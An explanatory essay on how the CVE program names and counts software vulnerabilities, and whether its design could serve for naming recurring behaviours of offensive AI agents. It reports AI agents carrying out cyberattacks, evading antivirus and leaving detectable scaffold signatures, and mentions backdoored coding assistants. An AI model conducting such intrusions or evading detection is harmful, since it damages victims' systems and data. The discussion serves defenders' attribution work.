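# CVE as a model for naming the behaviour of offensive AI agents

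## Why software flaws got shared names, and why AI agents might need them

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known security flaws in software. Each flaw has an identifier, called a CVE ID (for example, CVE-2025-6514), and a short entry, called a CVE Record, which describes the flaw and names at least one product that has or may have it. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government, started the list in 1999. When a scanner's output, a vendor's bulletin and a newspaper article all use the same CVE ID, readers know they refer to the same flaw. AI agents now carry out parts of real cyberattacks, but investigators have no shared identifiers for agent behaviours that recur across attacks. Whether CVE's design could provide them depends partly on what problem it solved in 1999.

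### The naming problem of 1999

At that time, MITRE ran network scanners, which probe computers for weaknesses, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks in progress. These tools came from many vendors, and MITRE wanted all their results in one database. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, by two MITRE employees (Mann and Christey, 1999), explained that this was laborious because every product had its own list of flaws, under its own labels.

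Their example was a flaw from 1991 in the Network File System (NFS), which lets computers share files over a network. A computer accesses a shared file by presenting a token called a file handle, and intruders could guess valid handles and reach files they had no right to see. The flaw was listed as "nfs-guess" in the X-Force database and as "NFS file handle guessing check" in a product named CyberCop Scanner. CERT, the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, had covered it along with several other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". No program could detect that these three entries overlapped, so someone who knew the subject had to read the descriptions, which were often vague or very long, and decide.

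Counting flaws was also hard. CyberCop Scanner had 13 probes related to NFS, and its documentation listed the same six CERT advisories for all of them. A search for NFS returned 20 entries in X-Force and four in a third database. Mann and Christey asked how many NFS flaws there were and could not say. NFS was not unusual. In *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats*, a news report on the finished list, Jackson reported that one web-server flaw had ten names and descriptions in various vendors' databases.

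Matching *n* databases pair by pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate mappings, and somebody has to maintain them all. Ten databases need 45 mappings and twenty need 190. If each database is mapped to one common list instead, ten databases need only ten mappings. Mann and Christey proposed such a list to serve as a "logical bridge" between databases "and nothing more". The list also had to be public. X-Force was among the most complete databases of the day, but its owner held the copyright and others could not freely pass it on.

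Each entry would have a unique name and enough description to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. Severity, cause and remedy would stay in the databases being linked, whose owners could record them as they liked. Entries were kept this minimal because MITRE had tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected, found that nobody had reliable information down to the level of versions and patches, and stopped trying to be that precise for the time being. Mann and Christey reasoned that if people could not agree on how to record something that innocuous, every further field would be one more thing to argue about.

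They conceded that two databases matched through a common list may fit together less exactly than two compared directly, because entries seldom correspond one to one. The CERT advisory, for instance, covers more than guessable file handles. So they suggested that a database entry could equal a list entry, subsume it, or merely intersect with it. If a CyberCop probe and an X-Force record both equal the same list entry, they match each other, and nobody has to compare them directly. If both merely intersect with that entry, they may have nothing in common.

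By April 1999 MITRE had a draft CVE list with 663 entries. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) used it to make comparisons that had previously been extremely slow. One security tool covered 30% of the entries and another covered 41%. CERT's advisories covered 14%, and a well-known hacker site covered 7%.

### Listing before classifying

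Several research groups were working on taxonomies of software flaws in 1999, but Mann and Christey argued that a shared list should not wait for them to finish. They quoted Eric Scerri's account of the history of chemistry, in which Antoine Lavoisier and three colleagues drew up a list of the 33 known elements in 1787. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which put the elements into a logical order, appeared in 1869. Chemists used plain lists for the more than eighty years in between, and Mann and Christey suggested it "could be argued" that these lists gave chemists the common vocabulary on which Mendeleev's work depended.

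They expected some early names to be wrong. Zoologists once classified the grizzly, the Kodiak bear, the brown bear and the California golden bear as separate species, and later merged them into one, *Ursus arctos*. People can work with a flawed set of names as long as they agree on how to revise it.

The chemical analogy is limited because a chemist could test whether two samples were the same element. A list of flaws needs a comparable way to tell whether two reports concern the same flaw, and Mann and Christey saw that the word "vulnerability" did not provide one. Ranks show how finely animals are divided, so "bear" belongs on a list of families and "Kodiak bear" on a list of subspecies. The word "vulnerability" does not specify a level of detail, so a list of vulnerabilities might have a single entry for "buffer overflow", which is a whole class of programming error, or a separate entry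 for every faulty version of every program.

They answered that existing practice had roughly settled the matter. Most scanners and detection systems of the time covered NFS file-handle guessing and a handful of other famous problems at about the same level of detail, which was finer than "buffer overflow" and coarser than an individual fault in an individual piece of software. MITRE could therefore base its list on what the tools already did, without a theory of what a vulnerability is. The programme has since written explicit counting rules.

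CVE did not always give each flaw its own entry. Baker and colleagues give the example of default accounts that come without a password. Dozens of these, perhaps hundreds, were well known, and listing each one would have made CVE harder to maintain and search. They also credit much of the project's progress to its narrow scope. CVE covers flaws in computer systems and leaves out what they call "threat agents or attack tools". An AI system that breaks into networks is arguably both, so a list of agent behaviours would cover something CVE's founders deliberately left out.

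### Agents, scaffolds and signatures

An offensive agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of a cyberattack using tools, with or without a person directing it. Attackers have automated their work for decades, but older programs mostly run a fixed sequence of steps until a person rewrites it. An agent adjusts its next step based on the result of the last one, which the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) treats as the main difference between agents and older programs.

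A language model by itself only produces text. The software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act is the scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. A configuration is one combination of model version, prompt, scaffold and tools. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which the attacker ran the model DeepSeek in a scaffold named Hermes Agent. Investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks discovered this from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed. If the attacker had put another model into Hermes Agent or rewritten the prompt, that would have been a different configuration.

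Defenders seldom get to read an attacker's logs, but they may have a behavioural signature, a pattern in what an agent does that might let them recognise it again. Suppose a defender plants a false password on a decoy server. Some scaffolds blank out part of anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it, so an agent on such a scaffold may try to log in with the shortened version. An agent on a scaffold without this feature would send the whole password. Pasquini and colleagues use this difference, among others, to tell scaffolds apart from the outside.

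The shortened password is a different kind of evidence from an indicator of compromise, which is a concrete trace such as the login's IP address. The attacker can change address in minutes, and the password will still arrive shortened. But the pattern identifies only the scaffold, since another attacker running a different model on the same scaffold would produce it too. A signature therefore does not necessarily identify one configuration, let alone one attacker. An agent's working habits could also serve as signatures. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) links separate sessions by the tools an agent calls, how it recovers when a step fails, its timing and its writing style, with the strongest score coming from tool use and style.

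### Flaw, incident or behaviour

"Naming what AI agents do" can mean at least three different things, and existing schemes already handle two of them to some extent.

A name can refer to a flaw in an agent. AI coding assistants have security holes like other software. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that researchers found 30 vulnerabilities in the AI coding tools they tested, and that 24 of these received CVE IDs.

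A name can also refer to a single incident with particular victims. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, has a numbered report on a 2025 campaign in which emails to Ukrainian officials carried a program that used a language model to write its commands.

The third possibility is a hypothetical behaviour identifier, which would name something that attacking agents do across multiple incidents. The behaviour need not involve a flaw in the agent, which may be doing exactly what its operator wants. One break-in can involve all three. For example, an agent might get into a company through a flaw in the company's coding assistant and then try the shortened password on every server it finds. The flaw could get a CVE ID and the break-in an incident number. Neither would identify the password behaviour, which might also appear in an attack on a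 bank that has no coding assistant.

The Ukrainian case also shows how easily the naming confusion of 1999 can return. Ukraine's emergency response team named the program LAMEHUG, while Google tracked it as PROMPTSTEAL. In April 2026, nine months after the first reports, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, programs and groups, listed both names under the number S9035 (MITRE ATT&CK, *LAMEHUG*, 2026). The Russian group that investigators hold responsible has at least seven names. The Hacker News (2025) lists six, and Google uses another. S9035 identifies the program but not the behaviour of the model it queries, since the number stays the same whatever commands the model returns.

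### What defenders cannot yet refer to

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can spread one operation over several models and cloud services, so that each AI company sees only some of the requests and each victim sees only some of the break-ins. These parties have no common way to refer to a behaviour that several of them have observed. If one publishes a description, the others must read it and judge whether it matches what they saw, much as MITRE once did with NFS.

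The alerts that AI companies publish do not make that judgement easy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues found that some list the attacker's techniques systematically while others mention them in passing, and that few include specific indicators. Reports from Anthropic and Google referred to "Claude Code" and "Gemini" without giving the model version. Sharing may increase. In August 2026, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

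The closest thing to a shared vocabulary is ATT&CK, which numbers techniques, or general ways of reaching an attack goal. Anthropic has used it to sort 13,873 actions, taken by accounts that misused its models, into 482 techniques. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. But a technique number applies to anyone who uses the technique, so two agents that guess passwords get the same number even if a defender could easily tell them apart by what each does after a failed guess. Other catalogues cover attacks on AI. MITRE (2026) describes its ATLAS knowledge base this way, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems. As of early December 2026, no public scheme appears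 to number the recurring behaviours of attacking agents.

The 1999 case for listing before classifying seems to apply well to such a scheme, because classification in this field is about as unsettled now as it was then. Cisco explains in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* that it merged two categories of attack on AI systems, prompt injection and jailbreaking, after finding the line between them hard to apply. Five researchers asked to sort the hardest cases would probably disagree. Reaching agreement on a taxonomy of agent behaviour might take a long time.

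The argument about levels of abstraction holds up less well for AI agents. Mann and Christey could copy the level of detail for their list from existing tools, but there are no comparable catalogues of agent behaviour. An entry might be "sends back shortened passwords", "runs DeepSeek in Hermes Agent", or "asks a model to rewrite its own code every hour", which Google has seen one piece of malware do. Nothing in current practice favours one of these levels over the others, so the makers of a list would have to choose one and defend it.

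The behaviours may also change too quickly to be worth naming. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks, and they call finding them an open research problem. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, however, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked real campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools and still left distinct traces. This is decent evidence that agents have identifiable behaviours, but it does not settle whether the same traces would reappear after the attacker changed the model or the prompt. If they did not, a public identifier would be of little use.

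## How CVE decides what counts as one vulnerability

In 1999 MITRE based the level of detail in its list on the scanners of the time. Many organisations now assign CVE IDs, and any two of them should count the same number of vulnerabilities in the same report, so the programme has written down its tests for what counts as one vulnerability. The current tests are in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026.

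A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs. When a CNA receives a report, it decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, how many it describes, and whether each one gets an ID. The rules mark instructions as mandatory ("MUST"), recommended ("SHOULD") or discretionary ("MAY"), and the main counting rule is only a recommendation.

### Is it a vulnerability?

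Under the CVE Program's definition, a product has a vulnerability if an attacker can use at least one weakness in it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading data they should not see, altering it, or stopping a system from working. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy, including an unwritten one. Shop software that let customers read each other's orders would be vulnerable even if the shop had never published a rule against it. An older definition, on the program's 2021 *Terminology* page, required a flaw in a component and did not mention security policies.

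A bug that does not affect security should not count as a vulnerability. If the supplier (the company or project behind the product) accepts that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree. Insecure default settings usually count, but a well-documented change to them by an authorised user should not. Overwhelming a server with traffic is not normally a vulnerability, though the lack of a common defence against it may be. Detection tools are inherently imperfect, so evading one, as when an AI agent gets past an antivirus program, does not usually count either.

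What counts as a vulnerability can change even when the code doesn't. For example, faster computers have made some old cryptographic algorithms insecure, and CNAs may treat this as a new vulnerability.

Once a CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, it should assign an ID if the vulnerability is within its agreed scope and is public or soon will be. It should not wait for a fix, because the ID identifies the vulnerability itself.

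### Separate repairs, separate IDs

To decide whether two flaws count as one vulnerability or two, CNAs ask whether they are "independently fixable", meaning that a programmer could repair one without repairing the other. Suppose a login page accepts an empty password and a search box on the same site leaks the customer database. These need different code changes, so they should get two IDs, even if a researcher reports both in one email and the supplier ships both repairs in one update.

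The CVE Program's 2018 *CVE Counting Rules* treated two flaws as separable if the supplier could repair them separately, even if it didn't. They also gave a common sign that flaws are separable, that they affect different versions of the product.

Some flaws do harm only together, and CNAs must not give a separate ID to a flaw that depends fully on another. An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it, and the program carries on with a wrong, often much smaller, number. If the program uses that number to reserve memory, it may reserve too little and then write past the end, which is a buffer overflow. If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, CNAs should count one vulnerability, even though a programmer could stop the attack by checking either the calculation or the write.

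The 2018 rules also let a CNA count several bugs as one vulnerability when each was too minor to qualify alone. In their example of three such bugs, a program has lax file permissions, gives a temporary file a predictable name, and leaves a short gap between two operations. An attacker can use that gap to plant a link under the expected name and redirect the program to a different file.

If a CNA cannot tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID.

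### Shared code and shared specifications

Many products contain code that their suppliers did not write. Suppose 40 products use the same library (a package of ready-made code) to open pictures, and a flaw in the library lets an attacker take control of any of them with a malformed picture. All 40 products share one ID because the flawed code is the same. When one supplier updates its copy of the library, the update does not count as a new vulnerability, and the supplier's advisory should cite the existing ID.

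A specification is different because it contains no code. It describes how programs should store or exchange data, and each supplier writes its own software to follow it. If there is a safe way to use the specification but five suppliers get it wrong, each has made its own mistake and the CNA must assign five IDs. If there is no safe way to use it, the specification itself is at fault, and one ID covers every product that follows it.

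| Situation | CVE IDs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 products contain the same flawed library code | 1 | 4.2.13 |
| The library has two flaws, and a programmer could repair either one alone | 2 | 4.2.11 |
| The library has two flaws, and the CNA cannot tell whether the repairs are separable | 1 | 4.2.12 |
| 40 products have the same flaw, and the CNA cannot tell whether they share code | 40 | 4.2.13 |
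| Five products misuse a specification that has a safe use | 5 | 4.2.14 |
| Five products follow a specification that has no safe use | 1 | 4.2.14 |
| Five products are vulnerable, and the CNA cannot tell whether the specification has a safe use | 5 | 4.2.14 |

Real protocols do not always fit these rows. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), a post by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, compares two well-known flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. Both flaws affected many products, but Rapid Reset got a single ID, CVE-2023-44487, while CONTINUATION Flood got dozens across the affected products. Yet neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2, and no single fix resolved either. CNAs made both decisions under version 3.0 of the rules, in force from March 2020 to August 2024 according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, but that version had corresponding provisions.

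Semgrep concludes that "independently fixable" is too vague to be useful in practice. This seems too harsh for ordinary cases such as the login page and the search box, where most programmers would probably agree on how many vulnerabilities there are. The complaint is fair for protocol flaws, since one flaw received a single ID and a rather similar one received dozens.

### Why CVE stopped counting by type

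CVE previously used a different test. Under MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), analysts gave two flaws in the same software separate IDs if they differed in type or affected different versions, and otherwise gave them a single ID.

MITRE illustrated the choice with five flaws in an imaginary program. Three are buffer overflows and two are SQL injections, in which the program runs an attacker's input as a database command. Three flaws are in version 1.0 and two in version 2.0, and together they involve three input fields. An analyst could reasonably assign one ID for the whole report, two if grouping the flaws by type or version, three if grouping them by input field, or five if treating each flaw separately. MITRE's rules produced four IDs, because two of the buffer overflows were in the same version and shared one. Today's test would produce five if a programmer could fix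 each flaw separately.

Merging flaws by type could put many of them under one ID. For example, CVE-2004-0737 covers cross-site scripting flaws in eleven input fields of a single search page. Such flaws let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

HSSEDI, a research institute run by MITRE, made the case for dropping types in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which it wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. The security community had never agreed on what a type was, and people variously sorted flaws by cause, impact or method of attack. An analyst also had to research each flaw in depth to establish its type, and many of the people involved were unwilling to spend the time.

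HSSEDI accepted that types had once been useful for counting vulnerabilities. When few programmers knew much about secure coding, a dozen buffer overflows in one program could all come from a single failure to consider that input might be too long, so counting them as one made sense. By 2016, analysts might instead see a buffer overflow as the end result of an unrelated coding mistake. HSSEDI, the institute that proposed the new test, expected it to cut the time needed to assign an ID by about 10% but leave less technical detail in the entries.

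HSSEDI's second proposal was also meant to save time. For about 15% of the IDs that MITRE assigned, somebody had to investigate what security the product was supposed to provide. HSSEDI suggested that CNAs could instead accept a reporter's claim if the supplier agreed with it or if someone had demonstrated harm. It warned that this would produce some spurious IDs, which might lead a company subject to payment-card security rules to remove software that worked properly. The CVE Program adopted both proposals, and its 2018 rules let each CNA choose whether to rely on claims or examine the product's security policy.

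The wish to avoid long investigations may also explain why the table's two defaults for doubtful cases differ. A CNA merges two flaws in one product if it is unsure about them, but splits a flaw found in two products if it can't tell whether they share code. HSSEDI proposed both defaults in 2016, and either one lets a CNA assign IDs without further research. HSSEDI estimated that CNAs would miss about six cases of shared code a year as a result. Some customers would then waste effort on a flaw they had already handled under another ID, and others would not learn that they were exposed because no entry named their product.

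### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types that CVE removed from its counting. The CWE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product. For example, CVE-2004-0737, the cross-site scripting on that one search page, is an instance of CWE-79, which covers cross-site scripting in general. A single CWE entry can therefore be the root cause of many CVE Records.

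CWE version 5.0, which the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026) page announced on 28 October, lists 956 weaknesses, ranging from very general to very specific. The CWE Program's *CWE Glossary* gives "Incorrect Calculation" as an example of the most general level and "Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type" as an example of a mistake that programmers can make only in certain languages.

A CVE Record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability and should use a CWE entry to do so. Since August 2026, a CNA may temporarily leave this open if it lacks the information. Choosing the entry takes care because vulnerability descriptions tend to mix several kinds of information. The CWE Program's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* gives a sample sentence in which an "insecure direct object reference" allows an unauthenticated attacker to read sensitive data. Only the quoted phrase identifies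 the weakness, which is that the program returns an item to anyone who asks for it by name or number. The rest describes who can attack and what they gain.

According to the same 2024 guidance, the industry does not do this mapping accurately at scale. That supports HSSEDI's case. If the number of IDs still depended on vulnerability type, some of these mistakes would also produce wrong counts. Now they only put a wrong label on a record that people can still find and cite.

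CVE had been running for about seven years before CWE, which marked its twentieth anniversary in 2026. Mann and Christey had recommended creating a list first and a classification later. CWE is still changing. Version 5.0 renamed its "categories" as "groupings", because people confused them with classes, and added a way to record that two weaknesses overlap. CVE IDs are more stable, since the programme must not apply new rules to IDs that CNAs have already assigned. A CNA can still split or merge IDs if new information shows that the count was wrong.

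### A product, a version and a possible repair

The counting rules require a product to examine, and usually a specific version of it. Besides naming a product, a CVE Record should identify any versions that contain a fix. CNAs should assign IDs even to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and the rules still work there because an engineer can imagine what a fix would change.

People interpret "independently fixable" differently. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software related to the Erlang programming language, takes it to mean that a change to the product alone would solve the problem. Under the 2018 CVE rules, the test was whether one flaw could be repaired while the others remained. Two flaws fixed by the same small edit would each pass the foundation's test, but would count as one vulnerability under the 2018 rules.

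Neither reading fits the behaviour of offensive agents. For example, the scaffold feature that shortens passwords works as its developers intended, so they have nothing to fix. A list of agent behaviours would therefore need a different test for telling two entries apart.

### AI products and attack agents

Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence or cloud services. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report or assign an ID merely because AI is involved.

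The CVE Program's 2018 rules limited CVE IDs to products that customers could install or control, so a flaw in a chatbot available only as an online service would not have received one. Version 4.0 of the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) allows IDs for hosted services, but a record that covers only such services must be tagged as such. This change matters for AI because many AI systems run only on their makers' servers.

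CWE has also expanded to cover AI. The CWE Program added CWE-1426 for products that do not properly check a generative model's output, and later added CWE-1427 for products that do not neutralise input before it goes into a language model's prompt. A flaw in an AI assistant can therefore have both a CVE ID and a recognised weakness class.

Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.8 makes an exception for legitimate products that somebody has turned malicious. If an intruder hid a backdoor in a company's coding assistant, a CNA could assign an ID, and customers could use it to identify which versions to remove. An agent built from the start to break into networks would not qualify, however many victims reported it. Neither rule mentions agents, but it is hard to interpret them any other way.

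Many attackers do not need a purpose-built agent. DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, the model and scaffold in the Palo Alto Networks case, are hard to describe as deliberately malicious code, so rule 4.1.7 may not apply to them. Their use in an attack would still not make them vulnerable in CVE's sense, because the attacker was operating the software and it did what the attacker asked. If Hermes Agent had a bug that let an outsider take it over, that bug could get a CVE ID, but the ID would refer to the bug, not to anything the agent did to its victims.

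The status of a bug in a purpose-built attack agent is less clear. The 2018 rules and HSSEDI's description of the 2016 process both explicitly excluded bugs in malware. The current rules contain no explicit exclusion, but CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, which would rule out an attacker's private tools.

### Room for judgement

Under section 4.4 of the rules, CNAs should use their own judgement to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, how many vulnerabilities there are, and what "independently fixable" means in a given case. In unusual cases they should consult others, such as fellow CNAs. If they still cannot reach a clear decision, they should assign an ID so that people can at least identify and discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus on the issue develops, the programme must consider whether to update the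 rules. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can dispute it.

The main counting rule is a recommendation, so a CNA can put several distinct vulnerabilities under one ID without clearly breaking it. This has led to inconsistent counts. The CVE Board, which approves the rules, discussed such bundled records on 2 September 2026, a week after version 4.2.0 took effect. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list a plan to change "SHOULD" to "MUST" wherever the rules call for one vulnerability per ID, followed by a one-week vote. CNAs that did not comply could face retraining and eventually removal from the programme.

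Meeting participants pointed out that separate IDs help people who scan for flaws, score them, or track attacks that use them. They also noted that knowing about the fix may not be enough. A customer who installs one update that fixes five flaws may still need to find out whether an intruder got in through one of them beforehand.

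## How numbering authorities share the work of assigning CVE IDs

According to the May 2026 issue of *CVE Announce*, the CVE Program's newsletter, more than 500 organisations now apply these counting rules. Many apply them to their own products. In September 2024, there were 408 CNAs from 40 countries.

### From one authority to hundreds

In 1999 MITRE was the only CNA and wrote all 321 of that year's records. An Editorial Board with members from tool vendors, universities and the security industry voted on whether to add each candidate to the list. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), MITRE assigned nearly all IDs until 2016. Other CNAs existed by then but had little to do, though a few published advisories that MITRE used to write records. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, now a CVE Board member, recalls sending MITRE a spreadsheet of the month's flaws "when I remembered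 to do it". Reserving an ID could take weeks, even for a CNA, but an automated service now does it in seconds.

MITRE could not keep up as businesses used more software and researchers found more flaws in it. In October 2016 the programme began to require CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to publish their own records, and it recruited many more CNAs. The Board had concluded that no single organisation could do all the work, and the people closest to a product usually know most about its flaws. MITRE became a CNA of last resort, which assigns IDs for flaws that no other CNA covers.

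| Year | CNAs | Share of records from CNAs of last resort |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24 | 100% |
| 2017 | 78 | 50% |
| 2019 | 106 | 47% |
| 2021 | 209 | 35% |
| 2023 | 354 | 21% |
| 2024 (to 30 September) | 408 | 16% |

The anniversary report elsewhere counts 45 CNAs in 2016, but growth was steep on either count. Although the share in the last column falls, multiplying it by the programme's yearly totals shows that CNAs of last resort published roughly 6,000 to 8,000 records in every year from 2016 to 2023, while total output more than quadrupled. The new CNAs seem to have handled the additional records, leaving MITRE with about as much work as before.

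### Scopes and levels

A CNA may assign IDs only within its scope, meaning the products or flaws it is responsible for. A supplier's scope is usually its own products. A security research company might cover any flaw its staff discover, unless the product falls within another CNA's scope. Each CNA drafts its own scope, which its Root and the programme's Secretariat must approve.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) barred Roots from admitting a CNA whose scope overlapped another's. The current rules provide for overlaps, for instance when two research companies find the same flaw at the same time. The CNAs should first try to agree on who will assign the ID. If they can't, the lowest-ranking organisation that oversees both decides.

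Roots recruit, train and supervise CNAs. The software company Red Hat, Google and Japan's coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, are all Roots. CERT@VDE, a German response team for industrial automation, became one in 2025, as the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) noted that August. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, followed in November and serves European authorities and response teams. A Root can add rules for its own CNAs if those rules do not conflict with the main ones.

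Top-level Roots oversee the other Roots. As of April 2026 there were two, MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the programme. CISA's branch covers makers of industrial control systems and medical devices, according to Security Magazine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may become a third top-level Root. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) reports that ENISA official Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho hoped this would happen "in 2026 or early 2027".

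The Board is at the top and sets strategy and rules. Minutes of the CVE Program's September 2026 meeting list 24 members, including employees of Microsoft, Red Hat, CrowdStrike, CISA and NIST. MITRE also serves as the Secretariat, which runs the website and the systems that CNAs use to reserve IDs and submit records.

The CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation* page lists MITRE as top-level Root, CNA of last resort and Secretariat. As CNA of last resort, MITRE reports to itself as top-level Root, so the Board is the first level above it that is outside MITRE.

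Numbering authorities can divide the work by scope because a software flaw is in a product, and most products have a known maker. An attacking agent's behaviour may depend on one company's model, another's scaffold and the attacker's own prompt, so it would be much less clear whose scope the behaviour fell into.

### One flaw, from report to record

Symfony, an open-source project that makes components for building websites, became a CNA under Red Hat's Root in November 2026. Symfony (2026) describes the project's procedures in enough detail to trace a hypothetical flaw through them.

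Suppose a researcher finds that Twig, Symfony's tool for generating web pages, lets a visitor run commands on the server. The researcher emails Symfony's security address. Symfony checks that the flaw is within its scope, which covers the projects in five GitHub organisations, including versions it no longer maintains, but not the third-party code that those projects depend on. If the flaw is in a third-party library whose maintainers are a CNA, Symfony must notify them and let them assign the ID.

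If the researcher had gone to another CNA instead, such as a security company, that CNA would have had to give Symfony the first opportunity to assign the CVE ID, because Symfony has the most appropriate scope. The programme calls this the right of first refusal. We Speak CVE, the programme's podcast, described it as a new fundamental concept of the 2024 rules.

Once Symfony decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it reserves an ID and tells the researcher the number. Symfony keeps the details private while it works on a fix. Nobody can learn anything about the flaw from the ID alone, so both sides can use it in emails and draft advisories without helping an attacker. Before the programme automated reservations, CNAs received blocks of IDs in advance. Now they reserve only as many as they need, and they must reject any they don't use.

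On the day of disclosure, Symfony publishes an advisory containing the ID. The CVE Record comes at the same time or afterwards, because it must cite at least one other public source and cannot be the first announcement of the flaw. CNAs should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the ID and must do so within 72 hours. Symfony promises to publish the record within a day.

If a CNA misses the 72-hour limit, its Root may direct a CNA of last resort to publish the record and may transfer ownership of it. Until the record is published, the CVE Program's glossary calls the ID "Reserved but Public", meaning that people are citing it but anyone who looks it up finds no details. Readers can report such IDs through MITRE's page *Contacting the CVE Program*, and after 24 hours the Secretariat may publicly name the CNA that reserved the ID. If an outsider discloses the ID first, the CNA should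 publish the record within 72 hours of finding out.

### When a supplier refuses or stays silent

For a flaw that is already public, the CNA with the right of first refusal has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, does not answer, or has announced in advance that it won't assign IDs in such cases, a Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A silent supplier should therefore delay an ID by about six days at most, if somebody tells the Root promptly.

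A flaw that is still private has no such deadline. CNAs must answer requests "in a timely manner", which the rules do not define except to specify, for administrative contacts, that an automatic reply does not count. If the supplier replies that no vulnerability exists, the person who asked has to open a dispute. If the supplier accepts that the vulnerability exists but declines to assign an ID, another CNA with suitable scope can now assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, this case also required a dispute, even though the supplier agreed that the vulnerability existed.

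A researcher who is making no progress could trigger the 72-hour deadline by publishing the flaw, but attackers could then read about it too, perhaps before a fix exists.

Many suppliers are not CNAs. MITRE prefers these suppliers to request IDs themselves, but will accept a request from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The discoverer must identify what is affected, categorise the flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. MITRE then checks the evidence as far as is practical. It tries to prioritise covering many flaws over describing each one fully, so these records may contain less detail than a supplier could have given.

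Some CNAs have a "bug bar" and assign IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Researchers who find lesser flaws often dispute this. If MITRE, as top-level Root, upholds the complaint, it passes the case to its own last-resort service, where the case joins the same queue as every other request. CNAs of last resort may also limit their effort when resources are short. MITRE therefore seems unlikely to always meet a 72-hour limit, particularly in 2026, which it describes as a year of substantial challenges brought on largely by AI. Red Hat can similarly assign an ID at the end of a dispute if a CNA in its own branch has refused.

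### Keeping the name while the facts change

A CVE ID, such as CVE-2025-6514, consists of a year and a serial number. It does not indicate the product, cause or severity of the flaw, so a CNA can correct any of these in the record without changing the ID. For example, CIRCL's copy of a Linux kernel record, *CVE-2026-31712* (2026), shows that the record first appeared on 1 May and changed on 5 August under the same ID. CNAs should update a record when something important changes, such as a fix becoming available. For smaller corrections, they may weigh the effort against the value of the new information.

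The rules recommend how to choose the year in a CVE ID, but CNAs must not change a published ID to follow that recommendation. The programme once had to lengthen the serial number because four digits allowed only 9,999 IDs a year. This forced the makers of various tools and websites to update them.

CNAs sometimes assign too many or too few IDs. If two CNAs have each assigned an ID to the same flaw, they can merge the two by keeping one ID and rejecting the other. They should consider which was published first and which is more widely used, so they will often keep the more familiar one. Rejection requires a public explanation, which helps someone who finds the old ID in an advisory years later. A CNA can also reject an ID if there turns out to be no vulnerability. If a single ID turns out to cover two flaws, the CNA can split it and assign a new ID as necessary.

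Other cases stay unresolved, such as when a supplier insists that its product works as intended but the researcher who reported the flaw insists that it is dangerous. The CNA can mark the record "disputed" and explain why. The ID remains usable, and programme members who display the record must also show the dispute. CNAs should try to settle such disagreements informally before a formal dispute begins. According to MITRE, disputes are more common after publication than before, for instance because the supplier had no process for handling security reports.

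Since 2024 the programme has also let a few "Authorized Data Publishers" add information about a flaw to a separate part of the CNA's record, without altering what the CNA wrote. CISA was the first, and its additions include whether attackers are known to have used the flaw.

If a CNA assigns an ID when another CNA has a more appropriate scope, the Root should transfer ownership of the record to that CNA, and the ID stays the same.

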